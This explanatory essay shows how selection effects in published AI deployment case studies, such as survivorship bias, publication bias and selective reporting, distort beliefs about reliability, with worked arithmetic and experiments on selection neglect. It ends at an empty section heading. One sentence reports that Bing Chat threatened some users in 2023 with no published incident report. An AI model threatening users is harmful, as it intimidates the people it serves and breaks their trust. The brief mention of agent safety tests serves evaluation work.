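# Selection Effects in Published AI Deployment Case Studies and What They Do to Beliefs About Reliability

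## How failed deployments drop out of the published record

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) often publish accounts of how it went. A software company posts a satisfied customer's story, or a hospital team writes a journal article about a trial on its wards. Outsiders usually have little else to go on when they judge how well AI works in practice. Even if each account is accurate, the collection may mislead, because people often decide which deployments to write about based on how they turned out. This distortion is called a selection effect.

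A deployment is the use of an AI system on real work or real people, including in a pilot, a small trial run before wider use. Laboratory tests are not deployments, and neither are benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions developers use to compare systems. A case study is a published account of one deployment and its results, whoever wrote it.

Reliability is how often a system does its task correctly under the conditions in which people use it. NIST, the US standards agency, uses a definition from an international standard, under which a reliable item can "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval" and under given conditions. The time and conditions matter because a tool that works for three months on a quiet ward may not work for three years in an emergency department. Safety depends on how often failures hurt someone and how seriously. An error-prone tool does little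 damage if a person catches every mistake, while a tool that is right 999 times in 1,000 can be unsafe if the remaining case is a fatal dose. Calibration is how closely the confidence of the people judging a tool matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated buyer who feels 90% sure about each of many products is right about nine in ten of them.

### Twelve pilots and three success stories

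Suppose a company sells a tool that uses a language model to draft discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which medicines have changed. A hospital doctor checks and signs each letter. Thirty hospitals ask to try the tool, and the company accepts twelve.

When a vendor pilots an AI tool only in hospitals with modern electronic records and a manager who wants the project to succeed, hospitals that still scan paper notes never run a pilot, though the tool would probably do worst there. The published record then contains no failures from those hospitals, even though nobody hid any, and readers who work in them learn only about places unlike their own.

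Doctors in the twelve hospitals volunteer for the trial. Those who like new software sign up first, and those who give up after a week seldom fill in the final questionnaire. The people who join a trial or answer its survey therefore differ from those who do not, which is called self-selection.

Some failures go unreported because the organization using the system never learns of them. A draft discharge summary might omit that the ward stopped a blood thinner, a tired doctor might sign it, and the family doctor might correct the error by telephone without telling the hospital. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), an eight-week study of silent failures in one system of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), could include only failures that someone eventually noticed. Routine monitoring may not help much. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites an empirical study in which no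 standard metric detected more than two of seven ways that agents fail in live use. In one case, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five checks while the variety of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

Four of the twelve hospitals then stop early. Two stop because the drafts contain wrong medicine lists, one runs out of money, and one loses the manager who ran the project. The company's evaluation covers only the eight that finished. Leaving out the other four creates survivorship bias. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) illustrates this bias with a study of successful software start-ups that includes only companies still in business, so the study cannot show whether the companies that failed had the same qualities.

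Deployments that end early are hard to trace. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identifies 61 automated decision systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Governments had dropped 31 of these after putting them into use and only nine after a pilot. Of the 31, 17 had drawn critical press coverage and 18 had faced a government review or a legal challenge. Researchers can find the documents these events leave, but a pilot that ends quietly leaves none, so the count of nine probably reflects how hard failed pilots are to find more than how rare they are.

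In the invented hospital example, the tool saves doctors time at five of the eight sites that finish and none at the other three. Two of those three write nothing. The third had planned to report minutes saved, but it leaves them out of its summary and leads with the finding that most doctors enjoyed using the tool. Leaving out or demoting measures that went badly is called selective outcome reporting.

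That leaves six favourable accounts, and the company needs each hospital's permission to use its name. Two hospitals that did save time refuse because their rules forbid endorsing suppliers. Good results therefore disappear at this point too, but bad ones are more likely to, because a hospital with a poor result has little reason to agree to publicity and the company has little reason to ask.

The communications office drops one of the four remaining accounts because a saving of five minutes a day makes a dull headline. A journal editor who prefers clear positive findings filters accounts in much the same way. Cochrane, which sets widely used methods for medical reviews, defines publication bias as the publication or non-publication of results depending on their nature and direction. Reviewers can filter the published accounts again when they choose which to include. *Implementing AI in Hospitals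 to Achieve a Learning Health System*, a review of 26 studies, looked for successful implementations and acknowledges that it may have missed barriers present in failed ones.

Three case studies reach the public. Favourable results also tend to be published sooner than unfavourable ones, which Cochrane calls time lag bias. A year later, one of the three hospitals switches the tool off after a software update, and nobody updates its case study. The company's website still shows three successes, while the full record is twelve pilots, of which five saved time and two ended because of wrong medicine lists.

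### Motives for silence, including innocent ones

Vendors publish case studies to sell their products, so they are unlikely to write about hospitals that stopped using them. They may also have legitimate reasons to withhold details. A contract may require a vendor to keep a customer's results confidential, and a detailed description of a failure can expose patients' information or help an attacker. But companies also stay silent about incidents that the public already knows about. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company never published a report on the incident, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025).

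Company research does not fill the gap either. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from leading AI companies and universities. They found that the companies increasingly focused on the stage before release and gave less attention to problems that arise in deployment. Academic deployment reports are also sometimes written by people with a financial stake in the product. In *A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network*, all but one of the authors disclose that they hold equity in the developer.

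Customers also have reasons not to publicize a failed deployment. A hospital that bought a poor tool has to explain the purchase, may fear claims from patients, and may still depend on the same vendor for other software. Often the staff have moved on to other work. Such cases come to light when a researcher asks about them. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study in cancer care, participants described a commercial product that the hospital had validated before buying, but that still produced too many false positives (alarms about disease that was not there) in clinical practice.

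Sedley's *Missing Evidence* (2016), an inquiry into research that British government departments had commissioned from outsiders, found good evidence that departments delayed publication, partly to suit policy announcements, but no recent evidence that they had suppressed research permanently. Part of the problem was poor record-keeping. The Foreign Office and the energy department did not know what research they had commissioned because nobody held the information centrally. Rutter took this as the main lesson in *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy*. AI pilots have the same weakness. The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in government* (2025), a British parliamentary report, found no systematic mechanism for bringing together what departments learn from them.

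Academics most often cite lack of time when asked why they left studies unpublished. Song, Loke and Hooper (2014), in *Why Are Medical and Health-Related Studies Not Being Published?*, collected 54 reports of surveys on this question. Typically, researchers had never submitted 85% of their unpublished studies to a journal. The median share they attributed to lack of time or low priority was 33%, compared with 12% for negative or unimportant results and 6% for rejection by a journal. These answers probably understate the role of disappointing results. Someone with several unfinished papers will finish the one with the striking result, as Song and colleagues point out, so "low priority" can mean that the result was disappointing. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) describes the file drawer, the traditional name for where unpublished results end up, as a rational habit when finding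 someone else's failure took more effort than repeating it.

If accounts of deployments go unpublished for reasons unrelated to their results, readers have fewer cases but still a fair sample. *The mysterious case of the disappearing pilot study* (von Klinggraeff, Ramey and colleagues, 2023) followed 791 small preliminary studies of health-behaviour programmes from conference abstract to journal and found that only 49% were published. The odds of publication were 1.17 times as high for studies with statistically significant results as for the rest, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.81 to 1.70, so the study neither clearly shows a bias nor rules out a moderate one. Some sorting may also have taken place before the conferences, since 68% of the quantitative abstracts already claimed a significant or positive result. Even so, the study gives reason not to assume that every missing pilot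 failed.

Many people suspect that failed medical AI deployments go unreported, but there is little data on how often this happens. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* raises the possibility that unsuccessful evaluations of commercial and locally built systems stay unpublished, and *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* makes a similar point about failures and adverse events in hospitals. *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* reports that researchers had not disclosed findings from over 80% of completed medical AI studies after three years, but that rate alone does not show whether the undisclosed results were favorable or unfavorable.

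### How published evidence ages

Even an honest and complete case study can mislead if the system it describes has since changed. Suppose the discharge-letter company replaces its language model. An old report of wrong medicine lists may describe a fault that the new model does not have, and an old report of time saved may be out of date if the new model writes longer drafts that take longer to check.

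Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, distinguishes model age from claim currency. Model age is the time between the release of the newest model in a study and the study's appearance. Claim currency is how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after models and the systems around them have changed. A high model age does not necessarily mean low claim currency. Iacono suggests that claims about accuracy, or about what AI can and cannot do, go stale quickly, while findings about trust or the organisation of work may last longer. Nobody has yet validated this proposal, but scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, illustrate how accuracy claims can go stale. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% and its successor GPT-5 scored 74.9%, although the test set-ups also differed. Of 40 hand-picked studies, Iacono found 35 that included a model family with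 a newer public successor by the time they appeared. Only three had clearly rerun any of their tests on a successor.

The delay is growing in medicine. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) mapped 11,628 records. Among those that named a model, the newest one was on average about four months old at publication in early 2023 and about eighteen months old in mid-2026. Of the randomised trials that named a model, 62% tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints (papers posted before peer review), even though trials are usually the most trusted design. Much of the gap comes from which model the researchers chose, because among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other designs. Slow research does not seem to be the main reason.

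Readers make matters worse when they drop the model's name, and authors often drop it too. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, estimated that 52.5% of abstracts in their sample of AI evaluations drew conclusions about "AI" in general. They also measured how far the tested models trailed the best one publicly available at the time of testing, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points, somewhat more than the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later, higher-tier Claude Opus 4.5. Fewer than a fifth of the full papers stated when they tested the models, so this figure depends on guessed dates. Among the papers that did state it, the median gap was 3.52 points.

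Gringras and Salahshoor found that papers with negative conclusions tested models no more out of date than those in papers with positive conclusions. Newer versions also don't always perform better. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between two versions released three months apart under the same name.

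### Can it work, how often, and how badly does it fail?

Readers of case studies tend to treat these questions as one, but each needs different evidence. One well-documented success is enough to show that a tool can work. The three stories on the discharge-letter company's website show that its tool can, regardless of how many failures went unpublished.

Calculating how often the tool works requires a denominator, such as the total number of attempts, sites, tasks or hours. For the invented tool the denominator is twelve pilots, and the website does not give it. The rate also depends on what counts as success. Five of the twelve sites saved time, but the share of letters without an error could be high or low at any of them. A buyer who concludes from three successes that the tool nearly always helps is badly calibrated, even if every story is true.

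Small pilots tend to miss the worst cases, which determine how badly the tool can fail. If one letter in 10,000 contains an error that could kill, a pilot of 1,000 letters has about a 90% chance of containing no such error. An accident report of a single confirmed death would show that the tool can make a fatal error, but without the number of letters the tool had drafted, a reader could not tell whether that happens once in a thousand letters or once in ten million.

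## The arithmetic of learning from selected reports

Buyers who have read only published case studies can still estimate how often a tool works, provided they have some idea how much likelier a success is to reach print than a failure. Suppose a fraction t of all deployments succeed. A success reaches print with probability s, and a failure with probability f. Published successes then make up a fraction ts of all deployments, and published failures a fraction (1 − t)f. The share of successes among the published cases is

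ts / (ts + (1 − t)f)

If a tool succeeds in 40% of deployments, then 400 out of 1,000 deployments succeed and 600 fail. If 30% of the successes but only 2% of the failures are published as case studies, readers see 120 successes and 12 failures. Successes then make up 91% of the 132 published cases, even though most successful sites (280 of the 400) publish nothing.

### Odds and the selection ratio

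The calculation is easier in odds, meaning the number of successes for each failure. Dividing published successes by published failures gives

published odds = true odds × (s / f)

The factor s/f is the selection ratio, which in this example is 0.3/0.02, or 15. The true odds of success are 400 to 600, or two-thirds, and the published odds are 120 to 12, or 10. A reader who knows the selection ratio can recover the true odds by dividing the published odds by it. Here, 10 divided by 15 is two-thirds, which corresponds to a success rate of 40%.

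The publication rates for successes and failures affect the share of successes among published case studies only through their ratio. If both became twice as likely to be published, readers would have 264 case studies instead of 132, and 91% would still be successes.

Several mild filters in a row can produce a selection ratio as large as 15. Suppose successes are twice as likely as failures to get through each of four stages: finishing the pilot, writing it up, getting the customer's permission and passing the communications office. The selection ratio is then 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16.

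Readers rarely know the ratio, and they cannot work it out from the case studies. A published record with ten successes for every failure fits all of these true success rates:

| Selection ratio | True success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (failures twice as likely to reach print) | 95% |
| 1 (no selection) | 91% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 15 | 40% |
| 30 | 25% |
| 100 | 9% |

Collecting more case studies does not help. A thousand more would make the 91% figure more precise, but every row of the table would still fit the data as well as before.

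*Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) estimated similar ratios for academic research. This required either repeats of the original experiments or assumptions about how the results of precise and imprecise studies should compare. In experimental economics and psychology, statistically significant results (those too large to be easily explained by chance) were over 30 times as likely to be published as other results. In research on minimum wages, studies that found a significant loss of jobs were about three times as likely to be published as studies with no significant result. For studies of deworming and children's weight, the estimate suggested that significant results were less likely to be published, but it was too imprecise to rule out no selection at all. If 91% of published cases are successes, a ratio of 3 implies a true success rate of 77%,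 and a ratio of 30 implies 25%. Vendors' websites may well be more selective than journals, which have some reason to publish disappointing results.

When the published record contains no failures, the published odds of success are infinite, and dividing them by a selection ratio of 15 leaves them infinite. The reader can still calculate how likely such a record is under different assumptions. With a selection ratio of 15, a tool that works at 40% of sites has a 75% chance of producing three successes in its first three published case studies. With no selection, a tool that works at 90% of sites has a 73% chance. Three published successes therefore barely help the reader distinguish between these two situations.

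Selection also affects how much one more case study should change a reader's beliefs. Suppose a buyer thinks it equally likely that a tool works at 80% of sites or at 40%. A success at a randomly chosen site should raise the buyer's confidence in the higher figure from 50% to 67%, because a success is twice as likely if that figure is right. Now suppose the success comes from the published record, and successes are 15 times as likely as failures to be published. Successes would then make up 98% of case studies for the better tool and 91% for the worse one, so confidence should rise only to 52%. A published failure should lower confidence to 15%, compared with 25% for a failure at a random site, because published failures are rare, and much rarer if the tool is good.

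The formula works only if readers can recognise a published failure. On the discharge-letter company's website, a reader interested in time saved would count three successes when there were two, because selective outcome reporting disguised the third result.

### How selection inflates published gains

Many case studies report an amount, such as a percentage of time saved. Suppose the true gains from a tool follow a bell curve across sites, with an average of 5% and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 percentage points. The tool then makes things worse at about 31% of sites. Its vendor publishes only gains above 10%, half a standard deviation above the average, and about 31% of sites have gains that large.

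The average of the published gains follows from a standard result about bell curves. One divides the height of the standard curve at the cut-off (0.352) by the share of the curve beyond it (0.309), multiplies by the standard deviation, and adds the overall average:

5 + 10 × (0.352 / 0.309) ≈ 16.4

The published gains therefore average about 16.4%, more than three times the true average.

Whether the published sites really gained that much depends on what caused the spread. If the measurements are exact, they really gained that much, and the only mistake is for a new site to expect the same gain. Suppose instead that every site really gained 5% and the spread came entirely from measurement error, such as a quiet month or a few unusually fast doctors. The published figures would look identical, but a published site that measured again would find a gain of 5% on average. If half of the variance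 (the square of the standard deviation) came from real differences and half from error, the published sites would really have gained about 10.7% on average.

Statisticians call this second problem the winner's curse. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that the relative overstatement in statistically significant results grows as a study's power falls, where power is the chance of detecting an effect that exists. They also proved that when power is below 50%, the usual 95% confidence interval for such results contains the true value less than 95% of the time.

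Suppose a tool saves doctors five minutes a day, and a small pilot measures the saving with a standard error (the typical size of its error) of five minutes. The pilot has about a 17% chance of a significant result. Significant estimates will average about 12.5 minutes in absolute value, two and a half times the true saving, because an estimate must be about ten minutes or more to count as significant. A pilot with sixteen times as many doctors would have a quarter of the standard error, and its significant estimates would overstate the saving by only about 1% on average.

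Medical trials are often closer to the small pilot. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) calculated that a randomised controlled trial of median power that reaches significance will on average overstate its effect by a factor of 2.9. A vendor's pilot on one ward, with a handful of volunteers, probably has less power than most of these trials, which have protocols and statisticians.

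### Rare failures

Selection can hide most failures while barely changing the apparent success rate. If a tool works at 98% of sites and the selection ratio is 15, successes make up 99.9% of published cases. The tool fails at one site in 50, but only one published case in 736 is a failure. When failures are rare, the published failure rate is roughly the true rate divided by the selection ratio.

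Case studies often report no failures. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate in such cases, which is about 3/n after n successful tasks, with 95% confidence. If each task fails independently with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A tool that has drafted 300 letters without an error could therefore still make errors in about 1 letter in 100.

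*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. At the time, some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents, uses the same rule to plan its tests. Showing that an agent does damage in fewer than 1% of runs takes a few hundred runs without damage in each condition.

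Some statisticians think the rule is too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several such limits. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using other knowledge about the risk, since a deliberately cautious figure can lead to bad decisions later. However, the rule can be far too optimistic when someone selected the records because they showed no failures, a case neither criticism addresses.

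Suppose 1,000 sites each use a tool for 300 tasks, and the tool has a 1% chance of failing on each task. The chance that a site sees no failures is 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so about 49 sites have a clean record. If only those 49 publish, readers see 14,700 tasks with no failures, and none of the roughly 3,000 failures at the other 951 sites. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3/14,700, or about 0.02%, which is about one-fiftieth of the true rate.

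Each of the 49 reports misleads little on its own, because 300 tasks without a failure give an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate, which is roughly the true rate. The serious error comes from pooling the reports, which treats the luckiest sites as a random sample. Statisticians accept that a 95% limit will be wrong about one time in twenty, and the 49 clean sites are about one in twenty of the total.

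Even a few reports from sites with failures would reduce the error considerably. If one in fifteen of those sites also published, readers would see about 112 sites, with some 200 failures in 33,700 tasks. The resulting failure rate of 0.6% is too low, but it is of the right order of magnitude. Knowing how many sites had used the tool would help more. A reader who knew that there were 1,000, and that every clean site had published, could calculate the true rate of 1% from the 49 clean sites. This calculation assumes that the tool is equally reliable everywhere. If it is not, some sites are clean partly because the tool is more reliable there than average, and partly by luck.

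What a clean record implies for future use also depends on how many attempts the system will make and what happens after each failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies safety tests that start an AI agent at successive steps of a dangerous task to see whether it can complete each step. In one example, the task has four steps and the agent has failed ten times at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, then under the model's assumptions this record gives 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that claim for only ten attempts.

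### When to read silence as bad news

Buyers might protect themselves by treating a seller's silence as evidence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the idea with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent but may not lie.

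A seller with a full box of 100 apples will put the number on the label, because buyers will then pay more. Buyers can conclude that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, which gives a seller with 99 a reason to label too. The same applies to 98, and so on down to the empty box. If a seller promises "at least six" apples, buyers should assume exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. Economists call this process unravelling, and it ends with every seller disclosing everything, except perhaps one with an empty box.

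The argument holds only if sellers can make statements at no cost, buyers can check those statements afterwards, and buyers know that the seller has the information. Grossman notes that buyers can't check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, because nobody has defined "best". A hospital's report that its staff "love" an AI tool has the same problem.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. Buyers assume that anything he withholds is unfavourable, so he does best by revealing everything. Milgrom also considers buyers who can take in only a few items. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and buyers assume that every other item is no better than the worst of those reported. By this reasoning, a hospital that sees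 three success stories on a vendor's website should assume that every other pilot went no better than the least impressive of the three.

The hospital can make that inference only if it knows there were other pilots. Milgrom's main result in effect assumes that buyers can verify a salesman's claim to have reported everything, and the paper leaves open what happens when they cannot. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, addressed the related question of why managers withhold information whose release would not affect their firm's earnings. One of Dye's answers is that outsiders may not know whether the manager has any information. As *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises the argument, someone with bad evidence can pretend to have none, and someone with no evidence cannot prove that they have none.

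Suppose every tool has a quality score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely, and a company learns its tool's score only by running a pilot. Buyers think there is a 50% chance that a company has run one. A company that knows its score publishes it if it is higher than the score buyers assume for a silent company. In equilibrium, when buyers' assumptions match what companies do, that assumed score is about 41. Tools without a pilot average 50 and tools with a hidden result average about 21, so the tools of all silent companies together average about 41. A company with a score of 35 therefore stays silent, and buyers cannot distinguish it from a company that has not tested its tool. If buyers are 90% sure that a pilot took place, the cut-off falls to about 24. If they are certain, it falls to zero and every company discloses its score.

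The same reasoning applies to AI pilots. When a hospital announces a pilot with an end date and no results follow, outsiders know there was something to report and have some reason to suspect the pilot went badly. They can't draw that conclusion about a pilot they never heard of, so companies can hide a bad result most easily by not announcing the pilot. The discharge-letter company ran twelve pilots and published three stories, but to an outsider it looks the same as a company that ran three pilots and published them all.

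Even after announcing a pilot, a company may publish no results simply because publishing is costly. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises older models in which such costs lead companies to withhold every result below some threshold, including moderately good ones. Its own model concerns the age of information. If certifying a finding's date costs anything, holders of fresh findings pay to certify them and holders of stale ones do not. By the same logic, readers may suspect that a case study with no date or AI model version is old.

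*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that when disclosure is costly, full disclosure can still be an equilibrium if the cost never exceeds the benefit, but there may be other equilibria in which firms withhold results. Companies may also withhold good news. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) finds that holders of undated evidence sometimes withhold a favourable result that would have immediately improved the audience's opinion. Silence after an announced pilot should therefore lower a buyer's estimate, but the theory does not give a single figure for how much. Economists have also tested in laboratory experiments whether real buyers are as suspicious as these models require.

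### When selection does little harm

If the selection ratio is close to 1, readers can largely ignore it. At a ratio of 1.1, a true success rate of 40% appears in print as 42%. The ratio may be about that low among the preliminary health studies that von Klinggraeff and colleagues followed, where results had little clear effect on whether a study was published.

Comparisons between tools can also survive selection. Suppose one tool works at 60% of sites and another at 40%, and both vendors have a selection ratio of 15. The published success rates are 96% and 91%, so the better tool still looks better. But if its vendor is more candid, with a ratio of only 5, its published rate falls to 88% and the worse tool appears better. A buyer who compares vendors by their case studies may therefore penalise the more candid one.

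Selection matters least when the question is whether something is possible. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known mathematical problem. That one proof shows that AI can do such work.

Announced AI solutions don't show how often AI succeeds at such problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call them "a numerator without a denominator". To measure a success rate, they gave five AI models a fixed list of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with one attempt and a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none. The list included some of the hardest and most interesting problems still open, so the models would probably do better on a typical open Erdős problem. The models also had to write each proof in a computer-checkable language, which may have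 reduced the number they solved.

The mathematician Terence Tao made a similar point about earlier models in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Tao said that the successes people shared on social media looked amazing, but that systematic studies found AI tools solved any given problem only about 1% or 2% of the time. Even when a project covers a whole list of problems, its successes need to be counted carefully. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) discusses a project that screened 700 Erdős problems listed as open and classed 13 as addressed. Only five of the 13 were apparently new solutions the AI had found on its own. The answers to the other eight were already in the literature, so some of the 700 had not really been open.

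A tool that succeeds 2% of the time would solve about 14 of 700 mathematics problems, and mathematicians can make good use of it because they can check each proof and throw away the failures. A hospital would have no use for a tool that got only 2% of its discharge letters right.

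## Experiments on how people learn from success stories

Psychologists and economists have tested whether people correct for selection by showing them selected examples, explaining how the examples were selected and paying them for good answers. A large share of participants still judged as if they had seen a random sample, a mistake that economists call selection neglect.

### Bets on graduates and dropouts

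In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) asked 1,650 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to predict whether a college graduate or a college dropout was more likely to found a "unicorn", a start-up that investors value at over $1 billion. One group first saw five unicorns listed only with founders who had graduated, another saw five listed only with founders who had dropped out, and a third saw no examples. Both lists contained the same five companies, each of which had at least one founder of each kind. Spotify's founders, for instance, were Martin Lorentzon, who graduated, and Daniel Ek, who did not.

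The researchers disclosed the selection by telling participants that plenty of unicorns had founders of the other kind. They excluded anyone who failed questions about this, which left 1,317 people. Participants then bet on either an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout. They understood that both would come from a representative database and that they would win a dollar if their choice had founded a unicorn.

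| Examples shown | Bet on the graduate | At least "fairly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Five graduates | 87% | 85% |
| None | 47% | 74% |
| Five dropouts | 32% | 78% |

Five hand-picked founders provide no evidence about which kind succeeds more often, so the examples should not have changed anyone's bet. Participants were randomly assigned to a list, so the 55-percentage-point gap means that the list determined the bet for at least 55% of them.

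The confidence ratings suggest that the change in people's views was not small. On a scale from −100 (certain of the dropout) to 100 (certain of the graduate), the average was 45 among people who saw graduates and −21 among people who saw dropouts. A forced choice alone can exaggerate a small change, because someone with no firm view needs only a slight push to choose differently. However, people had little financial reason to think hard. The researchers set the chance of winning at 1 in 500 for either founder, so a bet was worth a fifth of a cent on average.

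Many participants also made up their own reasons, such as that graduates are persistent or that dropouts are creative. Among participants who offered an explanation, 85% of those shown graduates favoured graduates, compared with 38% of those shown dropouts. Vendors' case studies usually explain why the product worked, and Lifchits and colleagues expect such stories to sway readers more than their bare lists did.

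Everyone who saw examples was also warned about selection, so the experiment can't show how much the warning helped. A large effect remained despite the warning.

### How many people correct for missing cases

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) used a task with an exact right answer. In a laboratory at the University of Bonn, a computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants estimated their average. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the same side of 100 as their guess, and added numbers from the other side only if needed to make up three. Participants had to pass a test on this rule before they began.

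In one round, participants started with the number 150, and those who guessed "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70, and the best estimate of the average of all six numbers was 110. The four visible numbers average 130. The 74 participants who faced this selection answered 119 on average, about halfway between 110 and 130. A comparison group of 38 people, who saw a 70 in place of each hidden number, answered 110.

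Participants also erred in the other direction. In a round that started with 50, the visible numbers averaged 80 and the best estimate was about 97, but participants answered 91 on average. Someone who reads only reports of AI accidents would probably make the same mistake and become too pessimistic.

These averages combine people who behaved very differently. Enke looked for the rule that best fitted the answers of each of 224 people, who did the task in three slightly different versions. About a third were approximately correct, and just under a quarter ignored the hidden numbers completely. Most of the others were inconsistent from one round to the next but also leaned towards the visible numbers. In the comparison group, 80% used the correct rule.

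Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, found far fewer people who corrected fully. Their game resembles deciding whether to buy a product after looking at how it worked for earlier buyers. A project succeeds if three ten-sided dice add up to at least 22. An investor sees one of the dice and can pay £1 to receive £3.40 if the project succeeds, which is worth doing if the chance of success is above 29%. The investor can also look up past projects, but only those that earlier investors chose to fund. Those investors had each seen a different die.

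Suppose the investor's die shows a six. Such projects succeed 15% of the time, so investing loses money on average. Now suppose that earlier investors funded a project only if their own die showed six or more. Among the projects they funded, those with a six on the current investor's die succeeded 30% of the time, because the earlier investor's die was also high. An investor who trusts this record will therefore think the project is twice as likely to succeed as it is, and will invest.

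In the main online version, 202 people played the investment game, then made the same choices with the true chances shown and with the chances implied by the selected record. A person who corrects for selection should choose the same way in the game as when shown the true chances. Only 3% did so exactly, while 47% chose exactly as they did when shown the chances implied by the record. About 80% were at least partly misled.

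Some of this over-investment had other causes, because people also invested too much in a version of the game with no past record. Barron and colleagues therefore ran the game again with the threshold for success lowered from 22 to 17. Without a record, people came closer to the correct choices, but with the selected record, 79% were still at least partly misled.

### Skilled investors and a more misleading record

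Barron and colleagues also ran a longer game with 192 people in a Berlin laboratory. Participants played in groups of three and learned from each other's results over 20 rounds. The correct strategy was to invest only when the visible die showed nine or ten, which happens 20% of the time. In the last five rounds, people who saw the results of every project, including those nobody had invested in, invested 28% of the time, compared with 36% for people who saw only the projects others had chosen.

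In another version, a computer that could see all three dice replaced one member of each group and invested only in projects that would succeed. The human players knew this, yet their investment rate rose to 42%. Because the computer never failed, its record made every kind of project look better than it was. If hospitals became better at judging whether an AI tool would suit them, adopters' results would improve in the same way. A reader who ignored the selection would then become even more over-optimistic about how the tool would perform at a hospital where good judgment would have ruled it out.

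The bias disappeared when all three members of a group saw the same die, and they invested 29% of the time, about as often as people with the full record. Each player could compare a project with earlier ones that had looked the same to the person who chose them. A hospital knows what its own electronic records are like, so it can make a similar comparison if earlier adopters chose a tool because their records were modern. It can't do so if the case study leaves out the reason they chose the tool, such as an unusually capable project manager.

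### Why risky practices look good among survivors

Survivorship bias can make a harmful practice look like a good one. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, argued that it makes risky practices in particular look better than they are. Such practices produce large gains and large losses, and organizations with large losses tend not to survive. Business books and the press worsen the problem by focusing on the most successful organizations.

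An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 100 hospitals let an AI tool send discharge letters unchecked, and another 100 have a doctor check each letter. Without checks, half the hospitals cut their administrative costs by 20%, while errors raise costs by 30% at the other half. With checks, costs fall by 8% at half the hospitals and rise by 4% at the other half. On average, unchecked letters raise costs by 5% and checked letters lower them by 2%.

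Every hospital whose costs rose by more than 10% now drops the tool. A manager who visits the 150 hospitals still using it finds that 50 send letters unchecked and each saved 20%, while the other 100 check their letters and saved 2% on average. Sending letters unchecked appears to save ten times as much, although it is the worse practice. The manager could catch the mistake by asking how many hospitals started out without checks, because half of those hospitals have since dropped the tool.

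Hindsight makes the mistake harder to notice. Denrell says in an article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) that people tend to call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it turned out badly. Readers may therefore miss that a failed organization did the same thing as a successful one, even when the failed one is well documented. Denrell also concedes that knowing about the missing failures does not reveal what causes success, since chance and many other factors affect company performance.

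Lifchits and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to show that success stories alone can support a valid comparison under strict conditions. A characteristic goes with a higher chance of success if it is more common among the successes than in the whole population. If teaching hospitals are 10% of a tool's users but 40% of its successes, they succeed more often than other hospitals. A reader would need to know what share of users are teaching hospitals, which case studies rarely report. The 40% would also have to come from a representative sample of successes, and vendors don't choose their stories to be representative.

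### Which prompts and feedback helped

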